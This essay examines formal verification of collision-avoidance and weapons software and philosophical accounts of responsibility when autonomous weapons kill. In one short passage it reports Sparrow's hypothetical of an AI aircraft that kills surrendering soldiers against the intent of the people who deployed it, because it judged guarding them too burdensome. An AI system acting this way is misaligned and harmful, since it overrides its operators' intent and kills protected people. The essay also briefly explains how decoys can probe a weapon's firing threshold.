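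The collision-avoidance system ACAS X takes its advice from a table that a computer calculated in advance. According to Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, the designers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and assigned a large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to each alert. An optimisation procedure then calculated a score for each possible piece of advice in each sampled situation. In flight, the system looks up the nearest entries, blends their scores and picks the advice with the best result. Because nobody wrote the individual entries, the table is closer to a frozen model than to a list of hand-written rules.

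The table is also too large to verify directly, with at least half a trillion cases to consider. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked it indirectly, together with the system's developers. For each piece of advice, they worked out a "safe region", a set of positions and speeds from which following the advice cannot lead to a near-collision. They proved that the regions were correct, then compared the table with them.

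A simple case shows what a safe region is. An aircraft is flying level when its pilot gets the advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model allows the pilot five seconds to react, then assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft reaches the advised rate 3.1 seconds later, having climbed 39 feet, and needs another 2.4 seconds to be 100 feet up. That makes about 10.5 seconds in all. If an intruder at the same height is closing at 1,000 feet per second, the advice is safe only if the intruder is at least 11,000 feet or so away. (The proved version is stricter, because it also covers a pilot who drifts the wrong way while reacting.)

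The theorem has this form:

```
safe start  ->  [ (keep the advice, or give new safe advice;  fly)* ]
                no near-collision
```

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of", and the star means the cycle may repeat any number of times. The pilot may climb faster than advised, so there are infinitely many flight paths, and the proof covers them all.

It also rests on three assumptions: the system has perfect information about both aircraft, the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, and the pilot obeys the system. Jeannin and colleagues defend the second by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time.

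#### The counterexamples

A longer paper by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues describes a fuller comparison with the table. The table stores scores for combinations of seven quantities, including the aircraft's relative height, their climb rates, the distance between them and the previous advice:

45 × 25 × 25 × 33 × 101 × 187 × 37 ≈ 648 billion.

A computer cluster with 480 processor cores checked them in about eight days. The researchers counted a counterexample wherever the table's advice fell outside its safe region but other advice would have been safe.

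In one case, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. An intruder is 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and will pass in 20 seconds. If both continue, the pilot's aircraft will pass more than 500 feet above the intruder. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed at once would rise about 70 feet while levelling off, and the intruder would descend 500 feet. They would pass about 30 feet apart vertically, unless the system changed its advice in time.

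About 15 billion of the 196 billion combinations in which the system had not yet given any advice were counterexamples of this general kind. Most were much less serious than they might seem, because ACAS X deliberately avoids disturbing pilots early and can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. When the researchers allowed for one such correction, the count fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply they assumed the pilot would react. Even some of these may be harmless, because the safe regions exclude some situations in which no collision would happen.

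The developers had independently found the "do not climb" fault by simulation and were correcting it. The proof's advantage was that it supplied a standard a computer could apply to every entry, including ones no tester would have thought to try.

Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because they checked only individual entries, and in flight the system blends neighbouring ones. They did prove a theorem about the safe regions, and people who call ACAS X "formally verified" tend to confuse that proof with the test.

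#### An intruder that manoeuvres

Collision avoidance can fail when the other aircraft does something unexpected. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their TCAS instruction to climb. The other crew followed their TCAS instruction to descend. Someone reading the TCAS code could not have predicted the controller's instruction.

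Cleaveland and colleagues therefore treated the encounter as a game between two players who choose independently. They proved that, from suitable starting positions, the pilot can avoid a near-collision whatever the intruder does, as long as its acceleration stays within a limit. They point out that no such guarantee is possible against an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable than the pilot's.

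This is a better model of war than an intruder that flies straight, but the defender's proof assumes a limit on the missile's performance. An enemy designing a missile will try to exceed that limit, and may not reveal the missile's real performance until using it. Civil aviation hardly has this problem, because airline pilots don't try to collide.

### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took roughly 20 person-years. According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the ACAS X proof needed hundreds of hours of human work, although the paper's method can generate one of the proof's main formulas automatically. Updates add more work, because a proof about one version of a program may not hold for the next. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) addresses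 part of this problem by deriving the safety of a rewritten ACAS X model from the proof for the original.

Large language models have since greatly reduced the work that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

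Nobody is going to read these proofs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) gives their length in its title, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains why this need not matter. A language model may produce nonsense, but the proof checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again. People only have to trust the checker, which is a small program.

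They also have to trust the statement that the proof establishes. Anthropic's project proved that certain test programs built from the libraries would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume one process at a time, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. EconoTimes notes that the libraries may still have other bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and what to assume.

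Verification could plausibly have prevented the deaths at Dhahran. The Patriot's clock lost about 0.0034 seconds for every hour it ran. An engineer could have proved that the error always stays below 0.01 seconds only by assuming that crews restart the computer at least every 2.9 hours. That assumption would then have been written down, where somebody might have questioned it.

A formal proof would probably not have saved the crew of the Tornado. Engineers could have proved that the program labels every track that meets the missile criteria as a missile, even though those criteria were too broad. To catch the mistake, someone would have had to state a different property, such as "no aircraft on a normal approach to Ali Al Salem meets the criteria", and describe a normal approach mathematically.

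A weapon's designers can now prove many things that were once impractical to prove, such as that the program never crashes, fires outside a sector or exceeds a time limit. They cannot yet prove that it never fires at a civilian, because no one can write that requirement in terms the sensors measure.

### Neural networks

A frozen neural network is also a finite program, so in principle the same methods apply to it. But its code looks much the same whether it recognises tanks or translates French. Its behaviour depends on the weights, and no single weight works like the line with the safety flag.

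Researchers can still prove things about small networks. Engineers working on a version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft trained networks to imitate its table in about a thousandth of the space. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues tested a verification method called Reluplex on 45 of these networks, each with 300 internal units. Each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of units that are on and off. Reluplex rules out most combinations in groups. It proved some properties, found counterexamples to others, and ran out of time on a few. Later tools are much faster, but each of Lockheed's specialist dogfighting networks had about 40 times as many units in its hidden layer.

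The ACAS X networks were also unusually easy to write properties for, because their inputs are distances, speeds and angles. A property such as "If the intruder is far away and slow, give no warning" translates directly into numbers. Nobody can write a comparable property for a network that recognises tanks, because its inputs are pixels.

Engineers can prove limited claims about a network, such as that its label for one particular photograph of a tank stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1%. This rules out some forms of deception. But there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, and the proof covers only those that look almost identical to the photograph. It doesn't cover the same tank seen from a new angle.

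In a hybrid weapon, engineers can still prove how the written conditions around the network will behave. For example, they can treat the network's score as an arbitrary number between 0 and 1 and prove that the boundary check blocks every attack outside the marked area. The proof holds however badly the network performs, but it depends on the robot's estimate of its own position being correct.

### Who gets to read the code

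Reading the code requires access to it, and the armed force that buys a weapon is best placed to get that access. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes how the 2012 American directive required rigorous verification and validation of an autonomous weapon's hardware and software. But a force may depend on a contractor or an ally that won't share the source code. In 2009, the United States announced that it would not give the aircraft's code to any of its foreign partners in the F-35 fighter programme.

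Outsiders have much less information. Firlej and Taeihagh had to rely on public documents, and they note that some military rules, including rules of engagement, are classified. Even a leaked copy of the program would not include the doctrine settings and threat library that a crew loads before a mission, which can determine whether the weapon fires. Outsiders also can't check a state's claim to have verified a weapon, because checking a proof about a program requires access to that program.

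Keeping the code secret gives limited protection against an enemy who can watch the robot. If a gun engages anything faster than some speed between 0 and 1,024 metres per second, an enemy can fly a decoy at 512 metres per second, see whether the gun fires, and fly the next decoy at the midpoint of the remaining range. Ten decoys narrow the threshold to within 1 metre per second, provided the gun's other conditions for firing are met and the crew doesn't change the setting.

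A program can be much harder to predict from its behavior than from its code. At Manchester, Turing wrote a program that used very little memory and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to a new number. A designer could similarly use a secret number to scramble some of a weapon's choices, but the crew working beside it would find those choices as hard to predict as an enemy would.

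Crews rarely see source code and would have no time to use it. They need a short, accurate description of what the weapon will engage, where and for how long. How much prediction is enough is a matter of judgement, and Conroy expects this to vary with the people deciding and their military objectives. Verification can help because a person can rely on a proved property without reading the program. If engineers have proved that a gun never fires at an object moving away from the ship, a helicopter pilot leaving the deck can use that fact, as long as the radar measures the helicopter's direction correctly.

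## Who makes the decision to fire

When a Phalanx in automatic mode fires, nobody on the ship has chosen that moment or that target. Arguably the gun didn't choose them either, because people had already decided what it would shoot at when they wrote its threat logic, set its speed limits and switched it on. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus takes this view in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?*, which describes such weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers have made.

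The gun decides to fire in the thin sense that its program picks one of several outputs. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, points out that a driverless car decides in this sense to stop when a light is about to turn red. But we usually also expect whoever decides to have reasons, and we blame people whose reasons were bad. We cannot blame the function *f*(*s*, *x*), so if a preprogrammed robot kills the wrong person, the blame has to fall on somebody else or on nobody.

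### Robillard's dilemma

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, the philosopher Michael Robillard (2017) argues that an autonomous weapon must be either a genuine agent or a human institution in physical form. A genuine agent, in his sense, can guide itself by moral reasons and evidence, and can bear responsibility for what it does.

In the blog post *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard argues that responsibility for harm depends on whether the weapon is an agent. If it is not, responsibility falls on the people who contributed to the harm, to the extent that they knew or should have known about it and could have acted otherwise. If no one could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment malfunction in war. If the weapon is an agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, but it may then have rights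 too, and switching it off or making it fight our wars could seriously wrong it.

Robillard also thinks it makes no moral difference whether a set of procedures runs as software or in an office building full of workers. This comparison suits preprogrammed robots because a clerk with a checklist and a radar screen could apply the harbour gun's rule, only more slowly, and we would ask who wrote the checklist.

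Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, restates the dilemma as a numbered argument. He doubts that any AI program will ever be conscious, and regards such programs as the collective intentions of their programmers in physical form. He suggests dividing responsibility among many contributors by borrowing from the law of civil wrongs, including strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm without proof of fault. He worries that designers who believe in a "responsibility gap" will feel excused from responsibility.

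One step of the restatement is too strong. Robillard writes that if the weapon is not an agent, responsibility "necessarily" falls back on its designers, implementers and users, yet he also accepts that some harms are genuine accidents for which no one is responsible. His argument therefore shows only that when no one is responsible for a wrongful death, the use of a robot is not a special reason why. That is still a good answer to people who object to such weapons on principle. It is less useful to an investigator because, as a reader pointed out under the blog post, the chain of contributors may be so long that nobody can work out who should have done what.

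### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the idea that responsibility requires control. An operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by describing what the machine will do. If someone using a candle in the normal way burns down a house, that person is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

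A machine that learns while in use does not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory, and the people running the building had no control over it.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft with sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The aircraft interpreted the scene correctly, but may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

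Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers would be unfair, because they may have warned the buyers of the risk and could not control what the machine learned later. He compares it to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He thinks blaming the commander would also be unfair if the machine really chose its own targets, because the commander's orders did not determine what it did. And we cannot blame the machine itself, because punishment requires a kind of suffering that we could pity. Sparrow believes a war can be just only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such a machine would be unethical.

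He also has an answer to Robillard's dilemma, although he wrote ten years earlier. Child soldiers make decisions that their commanders do not fully control, yet they are too young to bear full responsibility. Something can therefore make decisions without being responsible for them, and a future machine might be in the same position.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that when child soldiers in the Lord's Resistance Army kill, nobody doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him arm and train the children are responsible. Giving a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it is at least negligent, and so is sending out a half-competent machine. This seems right about blame, but it doesn't defend Robillard's claim that every real decision-maker is responsible for its own decisions.

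### How much of the gap is left for written rules

Matthias and Sparrow both base their arguments on behaviour that a machine's makers could not foresee, and both attribute that behaviour to the machine having learned or formed its own goals, which a preprogrammed robot has not done.

Matthias argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some actions of learning machines, but he explicitly excludes preprogrammed machines from this argument. He says that a programmer who writes a program statement by statement controls every detail of the machine's behaviour and "can rightly be held responsible for any misbehaviour". He sees no great problem even with a large set of if-then rules whose order of execution the programmer cannot follow, because people can inspect the stored rules and correct them.

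Sparrow likewise says that weapons which merely act without immediate human control raise no new ethical questions. A commander who uses one accepts the risk that it will hit the wrong thing, as with long-range artillery. Sparrow is not entirely consistent about which weapons these are. His list of existing systems includes LOCAAS, the cancelled munition that searched for mobile launchers, and he later says that autonomous weapons differ from others in choosing their own targets. But his argument requires a machine that has desires or values it can revise, and LOCAAS had none.

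Most of the responsibility gap closes for written rules. Matthias overstates this when he says that people can always identify and fix a programmer's errors, because they can fix an error only after they know about it. The programmers of the Patriot's clock controlled every line of the faulty arithmetic, but to blame them for the deaths at Dhahran, one would also have to show that they should have foreseen a computer running for 100 hours.

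Sparrow suggests that anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because, when armies use them, no one takes responsibility for the decision about who gets killed. Anyone can predict that enough weight will set off a mine, but nobody has decided whether the person who steps on it will be a soldier or a farmer. This objection applies to preprogrammed robots as much as to learning ones.

### Kinds of case and particular people

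The programmers of the harbour gun decided that it would fire at any fast boat heading for the piers without an identifying radio signal. A commander decides to switch it on in a given harbour on a given night. If the gun then fires at a blue boat with two brothers aboard, nobody has decided to fire at that boat in particular, because neither the programmers nor the commander knew about it when they made their decisions.

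General rules also govern much of ordinary life. A legislature sets the penalties for burglary without knowing who the burglars will be, but a judge then considers each case. When a robot is in automatic mode, nobody considers the individual case before it fires.

In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) calls the programmer's choice of a target category a macro-choice and the machine's selection within it a micro-choice. He denies that the micro-choice violates the dignity of the soldier who is killed. A mortar crew that fires at enemy positions doesn't choose which soldier dies either, and whoever is killed happened to be in the wrong place.

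The comparison with the mortar crew is fair but limited. The crew chose a place and a moment, and what it knew about the enemy positions was probably still true when the shell landed a minute later. A commander who sends a robot on a three-day patrol relies on a description that may be out of date by the second morning. The less the commander knows about who will be there, the more the outcome depends on how well the programmers described the kind of target.

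### What a commander controls

If nobody decided about the blue boat, it may seem that nobody controlled what happened to it. Himmelreich answers with a definition. Roughly, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order such that

- if the commander gives it, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if the commander doesn't give it, the outcome doesn't occur in any of them.

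A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time controls whether that compound is bombed. If the order is instead to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets, the commander does not control whether the weapon hits any particular target, because in a slightly different situation it would have hit another target or none.

A deterministic program doesn't change this. With exactly the same readings, the gun would fire at the blue boat every time. But the relevantly similar situations include ones in which the brothers set out ten minutes later, and in those the order would not have led to their deaths.

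Himmelreich argues that the commander does control a broader outcome, and with it the risk. He imagines a killer who holds two captives and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer cannot control which captive dies but is plainly responsible. Since a commander may have much better intentions than the killer, Himmelreich adds a mountain-rescue leader who sends rangers on a dangerous attempt to save a climber. The climber and one ranger die. The leader wanted the opposite but is still answerable for taking the risk, and so must explain the decision and perhaps apologise. Whether the leader is also blameworthy depends on further facts, such as whether the decision was reckless.

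Himmelreich describes the broader outcome as "some target is bombed or no target is bombed", which is true whatever happens. His argument therefore depends on a condition he mentions in a footnote, that the commander has deployed the weapon. The commander controls the deployment, and the deployment creates the risk. This answers Sparrow if the commander could have left the weapon behind, but not if the commander had no real choice, a limit that Himmelreich accepts. It also doesn't settle what obligations the programmers have.

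### Responsibility shared by many people

Miller counts the programmers among those responsible because he treats responsibility as joint. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts confirm the report from a drone's pictures, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. Miller extends this joint responsibility to the designers and manufacturers of an autonomous weapon if they knew its use could lead to unjust harm.

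Joint responsibility is harder to apply to a preprogrammed weapon than to a drone crew. By Miller's definition, people act jointly when each does their part to bring about an end they all share. The programmers of the harbour gun and the commander who uses it eight years later can share the end of stopping attack boats, but none of them aims to sink a fishing boat. If they are jointly responsible for sinking one, it must be because they knew or should have known about the risk, and they may have known very different things.

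More practically, Miller suggests that armed forces can prevent gaps in responsibility by assigning duties clearly. If no one has the duty to check a gun's settings before a mission, everyone can plausibly say that someone else should have done it. If the force assigns the check to a named officer, that officer is at fault when it isn't done. Miller would still prohibit weapons that no human can override after activation, so he doesn't regard clear duties as a sufficient safeguard.

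#### Errors for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller divide the blame as we would for a bridge collapse. Engineers design a bridge to a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that law or morality requires of it. If a bridge with a 5-ton limit collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are responsible, and the inspector probably is too. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough could have done more good elsewhere.

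Public authorities have to set the standard for armed robots, engineers have to meet it, and commanders have to stay within the stated limits of use. Even if all of them do so, the robot may attack, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody would be to blame for those deaths. Unlike Sparrow's responsibility gap, this one arises for simple machines whose goals the programmers have fixed, so it applies directly to preprogrammed robots.

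They set two conditions for using robots. Enemy civilians must be at less risk than they would be from an all-human force, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows. If human soldiers would wrongly kill 30 civilians in an operation and robots would wrongly kill 10, the robots meet the first condition. But if engineers know of a correction that would reduce the number to 6, using the robots without it fails the second.

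The second condition is especially hard for written rules to meet, because they repeat their errors. Simpson and Müller also discuss a malaria drug that should cause hallucinations in no more than 1 patient in 1,000, so one bad reaction doesn't show that the drug is substandard. But a deterministic rule that wrongly selects one rescue launch will also select the next one that gives the same readings, and once an investigation has found the cause, another death from it can't be put down to bad luck.

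A party can owe compensation for harm without being to blame for it. A drug company, for example, may owe compensation for a side effect even if it was right to sell the drug. Leveringhaus notes that states already pay for wrongful harm in war, and that the United States compensated Afghan families after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and shot civilians. If a state compensates the victims of a soldier who acted outside the chain of command, it can hardly refuse to compensate the victims of a gun that followed the rules it was given.

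### The chance to change one's mind

Leveringhaus has a different objection to autonomous weapons, which he calls the Argument from Human Agency. A soldier ordered to kill can refuse. Soldiers have often not engaged the enemy even under orders, some of them out of pity or mercy. Once an autonomous weapon has selected a person, it carries out its program, and nobody is there to revise the decision to kill.

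Unlike Sparrow's and Matthias's arguments, this one does not grow weaker as a machine becomes more predictable. Even if a preprogrammed robot does exactly what its makers expect and they accept full responsibility for it, the person facing it has still lost the chance that somebody will reconsider.

Adding more rules cannot restore the chance to decide against firing at the moment of attack. Programmers might add "if a child is within 20 metres, hold fire", and they probably should, but that is also a decision made in advance about a type of case. A soldier may decide not to fire for a reason he could not have foreseen an hour earlier. A radio link that lets an operator call off the attack preserves this chance, provided the operator has time to see what is happening. Leveringhaus concedes that this time may be extremely short, in which case a supervised weapon is little better than an unsupervised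 one.

He presents the argument as a limited one. Enemy combatants have no right to mercy, so a robot that kills them does not violate their rights, and he accepts that saving many lives could outweigh the loss of human agency. He concludes that the benefits have to be high. The argument also has little force when the target is a missile, since nobody would want to spare it.

MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, defends weapons that nobody can recall. People may judge best before a battle, when their heads are clear, and reconsidering during it may only confuse them. A recall link also gives the enemy something to hack. Soldiers who do not have to kill in person may also be spared lasting psychological harm. And since nobody can recall a bullet once it is fired, a rule requiring a human decision just before impact would forbid every gun.

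The bullet example counters the demand for a decision at the moment of impact, but it is a weak defence of a robot on a long patrol, because a person who fires a gun can watch the target until about a second before the bullet hits. MacIntosh agrees that new facts can be a reason to recall a weapon, for example if many more people will die than expected. Such facts are much more likely to emerge during a three-day patrol than in the second before a bullet hits.

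### A mine and a cruise missile

Leveringhaus, in *Much Ado About Killer Robots*, observes that a landmine could already count as an autonomous weapon, since it needs no operator to blow up whoever steps on it. He suggests that killer robots may differ because they sense and analyse their surroundings, while a mine is only a mechanical device. That difference matters less to the question of who decides to fire than how much of the decision people have left open.

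Someone who lays a mine chooses its location and trigger weight, but not who will step on it or when, which could be the next day or thirty years later. A commander who launches a cruise missile at a particular building chooses the target itself. If the missile travels 800 kilometres at 800 kilometres per hour, the commander's information is an hour older when the missile arrives. The commander may still not know who is inside, but has decided to strike that building and must be able to explain why.

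Mines and cruise missiles both follow instructions that people fixed beforehand, and it may be impossible to call off either one, but the decision to launch a cruise missile is much closer to a decision about a particular case. This can change with the missile's design. Sparrow mentions an American cruise missile, the SLAM-ER, that can select a target after reaching its area of operations, which makes it more like a flying mine.

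A preprogrammed robot can fall anywhere between the two. Detailed conditions, a small search area and a short time limit all reduce what its users leave undecided. A time limit also helps address another of Leveringhaus's worries, that an autonomous submarine might stay at sea in working order after a war, like a forgotten mine. Programmers can write an expiry time into the code, but this safeguard depends on the robot's clock working.

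### Three people's decisions and one fishing boat

An invented case shows how responsibility might be divided. The programmers of the harbour gun have written its rule correctly, and the manual specifies a closed harbour and a minimum target speed of 25 knots. The officer in charge of settings enters 20 knots, a figure copied from another port, without looking at the trial results. That evening the commander hears of a possible attack and switches the gun on at once, without closing the harbour, which would have taken an hour. A fishing boat with a broken radio comes home at 22 knots, and the gun fires and kills two people.

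In the invented trials described earlier, the gun wrongly targeted 5% of other boats at 20 knots and 0.9% at 25 knots. Suppose 40 such boats cross the line on an evening when the harbour is open, and 5 when it is closed. The expected number of innocent boats targeted is then:

| Minimum speed | Harbour open | Harbour closed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 knots | 0.36 | 0.045 |
| 20 knots | 2 | 0.25 |

The wrong threshold multiplied the risk by about 5.6 and the open harbour multiplied it by 8, so together they made it about 44 times as high. Either the right threshold or a closed harbour would have saved this boat, assuming patrol craft would have stopped it outside a closed harbour. We therefore can't attribute 40% of the deaths to the officer and 60% to the commander, because the deaths required both mistakes.

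The programmers are answerable for the rule and should explain why the software accepted 20 knots without a warning. They are not to blame for the deaths if the manual was clear and included the trial results. If they left those results out, they share the blame.

The officer is to blame for entering a figure without checking it. The same figure, 20 knots, might have been defensible if intelligence reports had described slower attack boats and the harbour had been closed, because it would then have stopped more attackers at a fairly small risk to others.

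The commander used the gun outside its stated limits, which is normally enough for blame on Simpson and Müller's scheme. How much blame depends on how much warning of the attack the commander had. With an hour to spare, switching the gun on in an open harbour was reckless. If the attack seemed only minutes away, the commander may have been right to take the risk and would be answerable without being blameworthy. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, points out that a commander can also have dirty hands for refusing to use AI that could reasonably have protected friendly forces or civilians. The same holds for a gun with three written conditions, so a commander who waited an hour and lost a ship's crew would have had to answer for that loss.

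The commander's superiors may share the blame if they assigned nobody to check the settings. In Robillard's terms, the deaths were not a genuine accident, because several people could have foreseen them. Yet none of those people decided to kill two people on a fishing boat. An operator watching through a camera might have noticed the nets on deck and held fire.

Even if everyone had done the job properly, with the threshold at 25 knots and the harbour closed, the gun would still target an expected 0.045 innocent boats a night, or about one in every 22 such nights. One of those boats might be doing 28 knots because someone aboard is badly hurt. If the gun killed someone on that boat, nobody would be to blame as long as the gun met a defensible standard, but the commander would still owe the family an explanation and the state would owe them compensation. The people in charge would then know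 about this kind of case and would need a good reason to leave the rule unchanged.
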